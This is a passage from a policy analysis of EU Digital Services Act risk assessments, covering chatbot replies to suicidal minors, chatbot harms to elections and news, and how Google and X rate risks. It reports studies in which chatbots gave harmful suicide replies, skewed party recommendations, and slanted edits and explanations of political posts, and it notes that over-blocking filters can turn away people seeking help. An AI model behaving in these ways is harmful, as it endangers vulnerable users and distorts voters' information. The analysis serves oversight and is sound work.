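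Stricter checks would reduce these errors, but they would require more personal data, and some people might stop using a service they value for its anonymity. Article 28(3) does not oblige platforms to process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. A provider can partly avoid the problem by giving its strongest suicide safeguards to everyone, since an adult loses little if a chatbot refuses to help plan a suicide.

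### Assessing one risk: replies to a suicidal minor

To assess how ChatGPT replies to suicidal minors in the EU, OpenAI should first define which replies count as harmful, such as those that give instructions for suicide, encourage the child's plan or discourage the child from telling anyone. Cold refusals belong in a second category, because they may end the only conversation the child is having about their suicidal thoughts.

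**Data.** OpenAI would draw a random sample of conversations in which its software detects signs of suicide risk, and a larger sample in which it does not, to look for missed cases. At least two clinicians would review each conversation, including earlier messages, under strict privacy controls. OpenAI would also need test conversations in every EU language, including requests that users say are for a friend, and information from complaints, helplines and investigations of deaths.

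**Probability.** Suppose five million minors in the EU use ChatGPT each week and 0.15% of them show explicit suicidal signs, the same share as among all users. That is 7,500 minors. If clinicians find a harmful reply in the conversations of 2% of them, about 150 minors receive one each week. But the true share of minors with suicidal signs could be half or double the assumed one, and the share of those minors who receive a harmful reply could be anywhere from 1% to 4%, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 600 minors a week. OpenAI should publish the range and say which assumption contributes most to it. It should also state that it does not know how many of these minors hurt themselves because of the reply, and it should not enter that number as zero.

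**Severity and affected groups.** The harm belongs at the top of any severity scale because a child may die. The assessment should report separately on groups that may face a higher risk, such as children who write in less common languages, have long conversations or have registered as adults.

**Benefits.** Some children may tell a chatbot what they would not tell a person, and a good reply could lead them to help. OpenAI could count how many open a helpline link, though some of them may not call. Helplines could ask callers how they found the number. The assessment should include these benefits, particularly when OpenAI is deciding whether to restrict such conversations, but helping many children does not excuse leaving a fixable fault that harms others.

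**Mitigation.** OpenAI has begun sending some conversations that show signs of acute distress to more careful reasoning models, and has worked on making emergency services and trusted contacts easier to reach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It could also add a helpline for the child's country and ensure that ChatGPT still refuses to give instructions when a child says they are for a presentation. Alerting parents could save a child's life, but it could also endanger a child whose parents are the reason for the crisis, so this measure needs an alternative contact and advice from child protection specialists.

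**Testing the mitigation.** OpenAI could give all these minors a helpline link and offer a random half of them help with writing a message to an adult they trust. If 10% of those given only the link and 12% of those also offered help contact someone, the trial would need about 3,800 minors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups together would include roughly all such minors in a single week, so the trial would take longer if only some agreed to take part. It could not measure deaths, which are too rare, but it could check whether suicidal signs return in the following weeks.

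OpenAI would also have to repeat the clinical review after the change and after each new model. Before starting, it should write down what result would count as failure, such as no fall in harmful replies, or more children who abandon the conversation and seek no help. Otherwise it could present almost any result as progress.

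## Harm to civic discourse and elections

A chatbot can affect people who never use it if it changes how others vote or which newspapers survive. Article 34(1)(c) of the DSA covers negative effects on "civic discourse" and "electoral processes", but the DSA defines neither term. Civic discourse can reasonably be read as the public exchange of information and opinion on matters that concern a whole community. A false claim about hospital spending can damage it even when no election is near. Electoral processes are the steps by which people choose who governs them, from registering voters and candidates to counting votes and accepting the result. A false polling date damages an electoral process only if voters read it before the vote.

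Generated outputs can harm civic discourse and elections in four ways. A chatbot can give a wrong answer about how to vote or what the parties want. It can persuade the person it is talking to. Users can spread AI-generated fake images, recordings and videos. AI summaries can draw readers away from the news sites that produced the information, which is a risk to media pluralism under point (b). Each harm has to be shown with different evidence, and the case for regulation is stronger for some than for others.

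### What the Commission asks providers to do

The main guidance is *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), which the European Commission published six weeks before that year's European Parliament elections. It is not binding, but according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a provider that does not follow it must prove that its own measures work equally well.

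For services that can create misleading content, which would include ChatGPT, the guidelines recommend that the provider:

- draw election information, as far as possible, from reliable sources such as electoral authorities, and quote them accurately;
- warn users that answers may contain errors, and suggest where to check them;
- test the system on election topics with its own staff and outside experts before release, and then release it in stages;
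- choose measures of factual accuracy for answers about elections and monitor them continually;
- filter out prompts that break its election rules;
- make generated content detectable, for example with watermarks.

Services that can spread AI-generated content should label deepfakes and reduce the reach of AI-generated falsehoods about the electoral process. X has to consider both these measures and those for services that generate content, because Grok makes content and the platform distributes it.

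The measures should be in place from one to six months before an election until at least a month afterwards. At least one of the 27 member states will be in such a period for most of the year, so the provider of a large chatbot has little reason to switch them off. The guidelines also recommend testing whether each measure works, for example with A/B tests, and checking for unintended effects. They set no accuracy target, so a provider could decide that answering 95% of voting questions correctly was appropriate without clearly contradicting the guidelines.

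In July 2025 the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a set of voluntary commitments by platforms, became part of the DSA framework. The *DSA Elections Toolkit* helps national coordinators prepare for incidents, partly through rehearsals with platforms and authorities. In November 2025 the Commission launched its "Democracy Shield", which includes a planned protocol for coordinating responses to serious incidents such as election interference. *EU's Democracy Shield Prioritizes Coordination With Tech Firms Over Enforcement* (Jahangir, 2025) found that the Shield relied more on voluntary measures than on enforcing existing law.

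The European Commission is revising its election guidelines. According to its *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines*, which ran from 10 to 23 November 2026, platforms would test their recommender systems for manipulation before every national election and record changes to them in the six months before a vote. Within 30 days of the election, they would report on how they had reduced the risks and publish a version of the report. Candidates would get dedicated channels for reporting threats and impersonation.

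On AI, the draft would have platforms label deepfakes clearly, keep the label when users share them, and quickly remove illegal deepfakes of candidates. The 2024 text already recommended that labels stay on content shared within the same platform. None of the five main changes the Commission lists concerns chatbots that give the wrong polling date, so the 2024 recommendations remain the relevant ones for that problem. The record of changes to recommender systems may be the most useful addition, because without it researchers can't tell whether a candidate's sudden popularity followed a change in the algorithm.

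### Wrong answers about voting and the news

A voter who believes a wrong registration deadline may lose the chance to vote. This is the easiest of the four harms to assess because few steps separate the output from the harm, and reviewers can check the answer against the electoral authority's website.

Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation that studies elections, told the European Board for Digital Services that several chatbots had given inaccurate or invented information about candidates, parties, procedures and eligibility. None consistently directed users to official sources. The chatbots failed on basic questions as well as on prompts designed to cause errors, which makes the evidence more relevant to ordinary use than a test using only such prompts. The passage the Board quotes does not include a failure rate.

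There are better figures for news in general. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. The accuracy figure is the closest to a measure of misinformation, since a missing link does not by itself make a reader believe something false. The study did not test a search engine on the same questions, so it cannot show whether chatbot users end up worse informed than other people. The companies have since replaced the models tested.

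Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did make that comparison in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau et al., 2025). They randomly assigned people to research political issues with a chatbot or with ordinary web search. Across experiments with 2,858 participants, both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. The two studies are compatible, because an answer can have a bad citation and still teach the reader the main fact, and people who search the web make mistakes too. But the trial did not measure errors such as giving a voter the wrong deadline, which can do harm even if knowledge of political issues improves on average.

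Chatbots do worse when users ask whom to vote for. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority gave four chatbots invented voter profiles based on established voting aids, which match people's opinions with party programmes. In 56% of cases the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. For one chatbot the share was above 80%. Some other parties almost never came first, even when the profile matched their own positions.

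The test convincingly shows a fault, because the authority knew which party each profile should have produced, but it is weak evidence that the chatbots affected the election. Both favoured parties lost seats eight days after the authority published its warning. They might have lost more without the chatbots, or the advice might have reached too few people to matter, and the test cannot show which. For a risk assessment, the test is useful mainly because it is easy to repeat. A provider could run the same profiles before each election and either fix the fault or stop the chatbot from recommending parties.

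### Persuasion in conversation

Unlike a leaflet or television advertisement, a chatbot can answer objections. Two large sets of experiments published in December 2025 measured how much this matters.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Science), Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British participants discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The experiments covered 707 issues. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The most successful methods led the models to fill their replies with factual claims but made those claims less accurate.

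In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature), Lin and colleagues randomly assigned voters to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. Among more than 2,300 Americans, the model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the model supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The effects on opposition voters in Canada and Poland were around 10 points.

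These are large effects by the standards of political advertising, and random assignment shows that the conversations caused them. But the researchers had instructed the models to persuade, so the results measure what a chatbot can do when someone directs it to campaign. ChatGPT has no such instruction when an ordinary user asks it about pensions. For a provider, the experiments are good evidence of the risk that a customer will build a campaigning chatbot on its model, and of the risk that someone inside the company will give the main product a political purpose.

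A chatbot can also shift opinion without anyone intending it. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, studied models that edit people's posts, as a LinkedIn feature did for more than two years before the company withdrew it. They instructed nine language models to improve human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics, such as abortion and gun control, or turn them into posts, while preserving the writer's meaning. Classifiers scored each text before and after editing, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

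The edits shifted posts in consistent directions. Google's Gemma 3, for example, moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic in the main analysis except atheism, where it moved them towards opposition. The other models mostly showed similar patterns. The researchers excluded edited posts that reversed the writer's position, assuming few people would publish them, so the result concerns changes in the strength of a position that a user might accept without much thought.

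Tsirtsis and colleagues then used a mathematical model to ask what happens when everyone reads edited posts. Each person has a starting opinion and a stubbornness λ between 0 and 1, and repeatedly updates as follows:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' opinions after editing

In the simplest version, the AI pulls every post towards a fixed point ν that it treats as neutral:

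edited opinion = *m* × original opinion + (1 − *m*) × ν

The editing gets lighter as *m* approaches 1. The AI then acts like an extra neighbour, shared by everyone, whose position never changes.

As an invented example, suppose the average opinion starts at 0.5, the AI's neutral point is 0.7 and *m* is 0.9. One round of editing moves an average post from 0.5 to 0.52. If everyone is equally influential and has a stubbornness of 0.2, the average opinion eventually settles at about 0.557, a shift almost three times the size of the edit. With a stubbornness of 0.6, it settles at about 0.513, a smaller shift than the edit. Whether the network amplifies the edit therefore depends on how easily people's friends influence them, which varies by topic. People are probably more stubborn about abortion than about a new planning law.

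The editing experiment is sound evidence that the AI models change what posts express. The claim that these changes affect public opinion rests on the opinion model and on simulations using data from real social networks. Nobody has observed this effect in a population.

The same researchers examined "Explain this post", a button on X that asks Grok for background on a post. Using the instructions X had published for the feature, they found that Grok's explanations supported the post's position more often when the post opposed abortion than when it favoured abortion rights. They traced the difference to a single guideline in those instructions. This matters for the DSA because a guideline is a design choice that X can test before launch and change quickly. Tsirtsis and colleagues think existing EU law may not be enough to deal with AI that steers opinion in this way. Article 34 seems to cover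 this case because the feature belongs to a designated service, but X or the Commission would still have to look for the effect.

### Fakes that users spread

In the last days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin appeared on Facebook in which the candidate Catherine Connolly seemed to withdraw from the race. Connolly complained, Meta removed the video, and she won with about 63% of the vote. The video might still have kept some of her supporters at home, which could have changed the result of a close race.

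Striking cases like this are a poor guide to how common such fakes are. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (Stockwell, 2024) counted 16 viral pieces of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes during that year's British general election and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections combined, fewer than many people had feared. But these counts cover only items that became widely known, and video generators have improved a great deal since 2024.

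Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking foundation, told the Board that the risk from AI-generated disinformation had "increased exponentially" and that realistic fakes were displacing legitimate coverage. A fact-checker's own caseload could not prove exponential growth, because it also rises when the organisation hires staff or the public reports more.

Maldita.es' *Disinformation and Emerging Risks* describes how fakes spread. Some platforms pay creators through programmes that can reward harmful posts, and recommender systems then show those posts to more people, as Maldita.es says they did with disinformation during the DANA floods in Spain. A label on one platform also disappears when someone downloads the video and posts it on another. The 2024 guidelines cover preserving labels only within a platform's own service, so this can happen between TikTok and Facebook even if both companies follow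 the advice. Watermarks and attached data about a file's origin could solve this if they survive the copying and the second platform checks for them.

Fakes can also do damage without deceiving anyone. Once voters know that recordings are easy to forge, a politician caught in a real one can claim it is AI-generated. Counting fakes would miss this harm, so measuring it would require surveys of whether people still believe authentic recordings.

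### Fewer readers for the news

An accurate AI summary can inform readers well and still reduce visits to newspaper sites. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that Google users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when they saw a summary, compared with 15% when they didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary only about 1% of the time. As with SISTRIX's estimates for Germany, the summaries were not randomly assigned, so they may explain only part of the gap.

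Chatbots also send readers to news sites. Lorente and Gardhouse cite figures from the web analytics company Similarweb showing that ChatGPT referred people to news websites 25 million times between January and May 2025, up from 1 million a year earlier. That is still only 5 million visits a month worldwide, whereas SISTRIX put the loss from Google's summaries at 265 million clicks a month in Germany alone. The SISTRIX figure covers all kinds of website, so the two are not directly comparable, but referrals from ChatGPT do not look large enough to make up for much of the loss.

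Lost clicks are only an indication of harm to pluralism. The same loss may barely affect a national paper with subscribers but close a regional one, leaving some regions without a newspaper. A provider therefore needs to know which publishers lose readers as well as how many clicks disappear. It also needs to examine how its system chooses sources. If a chatbot took most of its political answers from five outlets, it could reduce the variety of views people see even if it sent those five more traffic than before. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that this question concerns every company that generates answers from news, not just OpenAI. AlgorithmWatch has requested data from Google to try to answer part of it.

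Lorente and Gardhouse also worry that ChatGPT may, over time, weaken the habit of comparing and questioning, because it offers one coherent answer while a search engine prompts people to look at several sources. This is plausible but hard to test, since a habit takes years to fade. The British trial found no loss of knowledge, but only after one session.

### From a changed opinion to a changed election

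A four-point shift in support for a candidate on an experiment's 100-point scale is not equivalent to a four-point shift in an election. One reason is that a voter who moves from 20 to 24 still votes for the opponent, so only people near the middle are likely to switch.

Participants in the chatbot persuasion experiments agreed to discuss politics and were paid for it, while real users can close the window or never raise the subject, so exposure may be lower outside the experiments. Luettgau and colleagues found in a survey that up to 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 election. That is a lot of people, but most of them were probably not using a chatbot set up to promote a side.

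Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg's team contacted some participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. That is unusually durable, but a conversation in March will have lost much of its effect by a vote in June. Meanwhile, voters also hear from friends, newspapers and the other party, perhaps through another chatbot. Some who change their minds do not vote.

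The table applies these steps to an invented country with 10 million eligible voters, 13% of whom consult a chatbot. In the first case, many chatbots with different slants compete, and a tenth of these users encounter a slanted one. In the second, everybody uses the same slanted chatbot.

| Step | Competing chatbots | One dominant chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who have a slanted conversation | 130,000 | 1,300,000 |
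| Switch their choice at first (3%) | 3,900 | 39,000 |
| Still hold the new choice on polling day (40%) | 1,560 | 15,600 |
| Turn out to vote (70%) | 1,092 | 10,920 |
| Remain after opposing slants cancel out | 546 (half cancel) | 10,920 (none cancel) |
| Change in the winning margin | 1,092 | 21,840 |

Each voter who switches changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains one. Neither change would affect the result of an election won by 300,000 votes, but either could decide one won by 1,000. The columns differ entirely because of how many people use the same slanted product and whether anything counters its slant. A provider with a large market share therefore has more reason to worry about a small slant than a minor competitor has to worry about a large one.

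No one can check such an estimate against the real result, since the election happens only once, and even a rerun takes place under different conditions. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election, which Călin Georgescu had unexpectedly led after a campaign centred on TikTok. When Romanians voted again in May 2025, Georgescu was barred from standing, other candidates had entered and voters knew about the annulment, so comparing the two votes cannot isolate TikTok's effect.

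### How much proof an assessment needs

A court needs strong grounds to annul an election, because doing so overrides votes already cast. Democracy Reporting International, writing about German elections, sees a role for national authorities and courts in setting benchmarks for when online interference has compromised a vote. A risk assessment, by contrast, covers foreseeable effects, so a provider must include a risk to elections even without proof that any vote changed, which almost nobody could supply.

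A claim that an effect is foreseeable still needs evidence. For wrong answers about voting, a test that finds errors is enough, because a voter given a false deadline might obviously miss the real one. For a political slant, the provider should show that the slant exists, estimate how many people encounter it, and use the persuasion experiments to suggest a plausible range of effects, including zero if the evidence allows it.

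The strength of the evidence matters more when the provider chooses a response, because the response must be proportionate. Weak evidence can justify adding a link to the electoral authority, which does users no harm. It cannot justify refusing every question about a party or hiding lawful claims about a government, because those measures would definitely harm free expression to prevent harm to an election that might not occur. The 2024 guidelines support this approach by calling for tests of a measure's unintended effects.

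### The free-expression objection

Critics fear that this category turns officials and companies into referees of political argument. In a democracy, voters are supposed to decide which political claims are false, exaggerated or dangerous. Under Article 34(1)(c), a company has to predict which lawful statements could have a "negative effect" on public debate. The European Commission then reviews the prediction, although its own policies on migration, climate and war are among the subjects of that debate. A company risks a heavy fine if it does too little, and seems much less likely to be fined for being too cautious. A sensible company will therefore suppress more than the law requires, without the Commission having to order it to remove anything.

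Officials can also be wrong about whether an election was run properly. In 2016, Austria's constitutional court annulled the presidential run-off because local officials had broken the rules on handling postal votes. A system designed to limit claims of "election irregularities", an example from the 2024 guidelines, might have limited a claim that turned out to be correct.

Generative AI makes the problem harder to see. When a platform removes a post, the user should receive a statement of reasons and can appeal, but nobody is notified when a model has learned to leave something out. If a chatbot omits one party's best argument from its answers, most users will never know that the argument exists.

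*The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), an interim staff report of the US House Judiciary Committee, describes the DSA as a means of global censorship. It cites a Commission workshop exercise that treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. The exercise gives critics a reason to doubt that officials will interpret vague terms narrowly, although it was not an enforcement decision.

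The Board answered this kind of criticism in its second annual report. It wrote that the risk to civic discourse is "not a catch-all category" for speech that makes debate unpleasant or adversarial, and that tolerating opposing and controversial views is integral to civic discourse. According to the Board, the risks lie in the design and large-scale operation of services, not in individual pieces of content. Measures against these risks must respect the right to receive and share information on politically sensitive topics. The Commission similarly describes its draft guidelines as content-neutral, "making no suggestion or request to delete lawful content".

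This reply deals well with the broadest version of the objection. A company that cited Article 34 to justify muting angry arguments about immigration would be acting against the Board's stated view. The emphasis on design also matters in practice, because a company can test a recommender system for fake accounts, or record changes to it, without anyone having to decide who is right.

But the reply leaves much unanswered. The Board is an advisory body, and the same report says that nothing in it should count as guidance on complying with Articles 34 and 35, so a company could not safely rely on the passage. The claim of neutrality is also only partly accurate if it extends to the existing guidelines. They recommend making disinformation less prominent when fact-checkers have found it false, and greatly reducing the reach of AI-generated misinformation about the electoral process. Both measures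 require someone to judge what the content says, even though neither deletes it. The Board also wrote its reply mainly with users' speech in mind, and does not explain what an acceptable political answer from a chatbot would be.

The objection is more serious for some harms than for others. It has little force against correcting a false polling date, because there is a right answer and no one has a legitimate interest in the wrong one. It is also weak against a rule on fake videos that impersonate a candidate to deceive, although the rule has to leave room for satire. It hardly applies to source displacement, as long as the regulator asks how the system affects publishers and does not say which ones deserve readers. The objection is strongest for persuasion and slant, where reducing the risk means changing what a chatbot says about politics. There the Board's assurance is not enough, and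 binding limits on what the Commission can demand would better protect companies and users.

### No agreed standard of neutrality

Such limits are harder to write because people disagree about what makes a chatbot neutral. If a user asks which party has the best housing policy, the chatbot could give every party equal space, so that a party with 1% of the vote gets as much as the governing party. It could give space in proportion to votes, which favours the parties that did best at the last election. It could report what most economists think, but some voters would regard that as taking sides. Or it could decline to answer, which is even-handed but leaves the user to find the information elsewhere.

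Researchers can avoid the problem when a task supplies its own standard. The Dutch authority knew which party matched each profile, and Tsirtsis and colleagues could compare an edited post with the original. An open question about housing has no such standard. Researchers can partly test the answers by asking the same question about two parties with the names swapped and checking whether the tone changes. This catches some double standards, but identical answers would be misleading if one party's leader has a conviction for fraud and the other's does not.

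A chatbot's stated views also do not reliably predict how it edits other people's writing. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked the models directly for their views and found only a moderate correlation (0.41) between those views and the direction of their edits. The models spoke in favour of atheism, for example, but edited posts to be less favourable to it. A company that gave its chatbot a political questionnaire and reported a balanced score would therefore learn little about how the same model rewrites or summarises other people's opinions.

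A provider can reasonably choose its own standard if it states that standard, tests each political function separately and publishes its results even when they look bad under a rival definition. If the Commission imposed a single definition, it would be making the kind of political choice its critics accuse it of wanting to make.

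## How companies rate the risks and who checks them

Providers choose how to rate risks, just as they choose how to define neutrality. Google and X both use a method that companies already apply to business risks. They rate how severe and how probable a harm would be, then combine the two ratings into an inherent risk, the risk before mitigation measures. They then account for those measures, often called controls, and report the remaining, or residual, risk.

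### How the ratings work

Google writes in its *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) that it developed its method "absent regulatory guidance", drawing on established ways of assessing business, compliance and human rights risks. It wrote 42 "risk statements", each describing a possible harm, and looked for possible causes of that harm on Search, YouTube and its other designated services. It then rated severity and probability, reviewed its policies, product features and enforcement, and estimated the residual risk.

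Inherent risk is hypothetical. Google notes that it does not reflect the actual risk on a service, because Google launches its services with protections in place. Nobody has seen today's YouTube without moderation, so Google has to guess how bad it would be, and its estimate of moderation's benefit depends on that guess. An AI developer can measure a safety filter's effect, at least in tests, by sending a chatbot 10,000 risky prompts with the filter off and then again with it on. If harmful answers fell from 300 to 60, the filter would have stopped 80% of them.

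X splits severity into three parts. "Scope" is the gravity of the harm, especially for vulnerable groups. "Scale" is how widely the harmful material reaches users in the EU, and "remediability" is whether a remedy can restore the victim's earlier situation. X also rates the strength of its controls, for example as "defined" or the stronger "managed", and multiplies the inherent risk score by the control score. It then sorts the residual risks into Tier 1 (critical or high), Tier 2 (medium) and Tier 3 (low or negligible).

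### Sexual deepfakes on X's scale

In its 2025 report, X assessed non-consensual nudity, including AI-generated images, as part of gender-based violence, along with harassment, threats and the exposure of private information. It said a few incidents during the year had shown how generative AI could increase such content. The table shows X's ratings from first to last.

| Step | X's rating | Main reason X gave |
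|---|---|---|
| Probability | Likely | How often X acted against nudity, abuse and sensitive media |
| Scope | Very high | Physical, psychological and economic harm to vulnerable groups |
| Scale | Low to moderate | Share of user reports about such content |
| Remediability | Possible to impossible | A remedy is unlikely to restore the victim's earlier situation |
| Severity | High | The three ratings above |
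| Inherent risk | High | Probability and severity |
| Controls | Defined | Repeatable processes, but "no proactive enforcement" for non-consensual nudity |
| Residual risk | Medium, Tier 2 | Inherent risk and controls |

X based the probability on its own enforcement actions and the scale on user reports. If X stopped looking for sexual deepfakes, it would take fewer actions against them and, by this method, conclude that they had become less common. User reports are also an unreliable measure of scale, because a woman cannot report a fake of herself that she has never seen, and the people who enjoy it have no reason to report it.

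X cites its connection to StopNCII.org, a service for victims of intimate image abuse, as one of its controls. The service turns an image into a digital fingerprint, or hash, which participating platforms use to find copies. This works well for a leaked photograph that the victim already has, but a newly generated fake has no hash for platforms to match until someone finds and submits it, and by then many people may have seen it.

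X wrote the report before Grok's image-editing feature flooded the platform with sexualised pictures, so the scandal doesn't prove that the "medium" rating was wrong at the time. But X gave deepfakes, sexual harassment and the exposure of private information a single rating, which made it hard to see whether the risk from deepfakes alone was already growing.

More surprisingly, X rated the residual risk of child sexual abuse material spreading as a "low risk item" in Tier 3, the same tier as copyright infringement. It reached this rating by assessing the inherent risk as high and its controls as managed. X rated the material's reach as only moderate because relatively few users reported it, although people who look for such images are unlikely to report them.

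In X's defence, a low residual rating means that the company believes its controls work, even if it considers the harm serious. X writes that it permanently suspends most offenders immediately and continues to monitor Tier 3 risks. But the published report lacks the enforcement figures behind the rating and any estimate of how much abuse material X misses. Hash matching relies on known images, so it can miss new AI-generated images of children, just as it can miss new deepfakes of adults. X also uses other detection tools, but readers cannot tell how often they recognise new images.

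### What gets lost when companies multiply scores

Labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" have an order but do not show how far apart the levels are. Numbering them 1, 2 and 3 does not add that information, so multiplying the numbers can put risks in the wrong order.

Suppose a company rates probability and severity from 1 to 5, with each step standing for a tenfold increase, and multiplies the two ratings to score a risk. A very rare, deadly failure rated 1 for probability and 5 for severity scores 5. A less rare failure that does moderate harm, rated 2 and 3, scores 6 and ranks higher. Yet the deadly failure has ten times the expected harm, because it is ten times less likely but a hundred times worse. If the company had numbered the same five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the ranking would have reversed, with the deadly failure scoring 16 and the moderate one 8.

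X's labels also produce a puzzling result. X gave elections and civic discourse the same main ratings as public health and well-being:

| Rating | Elections and civic discourse | Public health and well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Possible | Possible |
| Severity | High | High |
| Inherent risk | Medium | Medium |
| Controls | Defined | Defined |
| Residual risk | Medium | Low |

The components of severity do not explain the difference. X rated scale and remediability the same for both risks, and rated public health higher for scope. Perhaps each label covers a range of scores, so two "medium" risks could have different scores. X may have had good reasons for the final ratings, but nobody can work them out from the labels.

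Rating scales still have some use because they make a company compare very different harms, and a rough label is less misleading than a made-up precise number. X sensibly warns readers to interpret its scores in context, but it also uses them to decide which risks to tackle first, so a wrong order could send money and staff to the wrong problem. For risks that a company can partly measure, an estimate of the number of people affected, with a range, would be a better guide.

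### Controls without figures

Companies have the most freedom when they reduce the inherent risk score to account for their controls. Suppose a risk has an inherent score of 20 and the company multiplies it by a factor of 0.4 for its controls. The residual score is 8, which the company calls low because it is under 10. If the controls stop only 30% of the harm, the factor should be 0.7 and the residual score 14. Without figures on how much harm the controls stop, the company can pick either factor.

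X says that it considers effectiveness when it rates controls, but it explains the label "defined" mostly in terms of procedures that are formalised, documented and repeatable. These qualities are useful because a process is hard to improve when every employee carries it out differently. But they don't show that a control is effective, since a well-documented filter that runs the same way every day can still miss most deepfakes.

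Where X does give figures, they do not always support its conclusion. Between October 2024 and March 2025, it received more than 335,000 reports of illegal content from EU users and agreed with over 120,000 of them. People appealed against 1,952 decisions, and X reversed 363. X treats these small numbers as a sign of high accuracy, but it reversed almost 19% of the decisions that people challenged.

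Neither reading of the appeals gives X's true error rate, because many people never appeal and those who do may have unusually strong cases. X could estimate the rate by having experienced reviewers check a random sample of decisions without knowing the original result.

Microsoft (2025) describes more useful evidence for Bing's generative AI. Bing uses classifiers to spot requests that could lead to harmful answers, and it may withhold the answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search. Microsoft tracks the classifiers' precision (the share of flagged requests that are truly risky) and recall (the share of risky requests that they flag), as well as how often they block too much or too little. A control rating based on these figures would reflect measured performance. It would also show a control's drawbacks, since a filter that blocks half of all questions about suicide could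 turn away people looking for help.

### Generative AI in the 2026 reports

In their 2025 reports, most companies treated AI as an emerging threat. Scott and Jahangir found that by 2026, companies were considering generative AI when they assessed every kind of harm. But the companies differ in whether they look at their own AI products or what other people make with AI.

Google has moved towards examining its own AI products. In the summary of its 2025 report, it described generative AI mainly as a tool that makes scams, misleading information and child abuse material easier to produce. In 2026 it added the risks of self-harm and unhealthy relationships with chatbots, which affect the person using the AI. To reduce these risks, a company has to change how the AI responds, because removing posts does not address them.

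X acknowledged in 2026 that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. But according to Scott and Jahangir, it discussed this mostly as a problem of content made elsewhere, although the Commission was already investigating images made by Grok. Bouchaud notes that in earlier reports X had named generative AI as a significant source of risk without mentioning Grok.

X's stated policy is to enforce its rules whether or not AI made the content. This is reasonable for moderation, because a victim is equally humiliated whichever program made the picture, but it is a poor basis for a risk assessment. X can only try to find deepfakes made with another company's tool, but it can prevent Grok from making them. If X assesses both as uploads, it leaves out its most effective measure.

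AliExpress has more reason to focus on content from outside the company, because its concern about AI-written fake reviews is mainly about text that other people submit to its marketplace. Still, it could have done more than observe that such reviews are hard to detect. It could have several language models write 1,000 fake reviews, mix them with reviews from confirmed buyers and count how many of the fakes its software catches. Repeating the test every year would show whether the software was keeping up with the models.

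### What critics found and how others answer them

In *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), two civil society groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy, compared how companies assessed risks to civic discourse in reports published in late 2025 and a year earlier. They found little progress. Companies still blamed "bad actors" for most of the harm and rarely examined how their own ranking systems or payments to creators might contribute. They also treated civic discourse mainly as a matter of disinformation around elections.

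The two groups' most useful criticism is that companies listed many measures but gave no baseline, measured outcome or comparison with what would have happened otherwise. For example, a company might write that it labels misleading posts about voting. To judge how well the labels work, a reader would need to know how many people believed such posts before the company introduced labels, how many believe them now, and whether removing the posts from recommendations would have worked better.

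The groups rated Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X on four benchmarks, using a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong". None of the 20 ratings was higher than "limited", the middle of the scale. Meta received the only "very weak" rating, for how far outsiders can assess its mitigation measures. The groups also noted that its reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although political influencers and young users matter more on Instagram. X did slightly better than Meta, partly because it wrote more openly about people who stop speaking for fear of abuse.

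These ratings have some of the same weaknesses as the companies' own. The groups published the questions they asked but no rule for turning the answers into "weak" or "limited", so another reader might have rated the reports differently. The lack of outcome data is a stronger finding than the ratings, because anyone can check it by reading the reports.

Companies can answer that nobody has told them what method to use. The Board's yearly reports haven't provided one. The first report drew heavily on the companies' own filings. Its section on free speech, for instance, repeated X's statement that abuse leads to "self-censorship", according to Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*. The report also collected examples of mitigation measures, such as software that recognises emojis used as code for illegal drugs, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital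 Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*. But Liberties and its partner found that the Board did not judge whether such measures worked.

Watolla, who also criticised the first report, found that companies divide severity in different ways. The Board therefore cannot add up their ratings or say which service is most dangerous.

The European Board for Digital Services published its second report in July 2026, almost three years after the first companies had to assess their risks. The Board says neither of its reports is meant as guidance on Articles 34 and 35. That is fair for a document that summarises what companies and researchers have found, but it is less satisfactory as a long-term position. Article 35(2) requires the yearly reports to include best practices for reducing risks, and the Board cannot identify those without some view of what works.

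Leaving the method open made sense at first because, as Liberties and its partner accept, different formats could reveal problems that a rigid template would have hidden. That reason has weakened with each yearly cycle. The Commission could now require a few common figures, such as the error rates of important filters, and still let companies analyse their risks in their own way.

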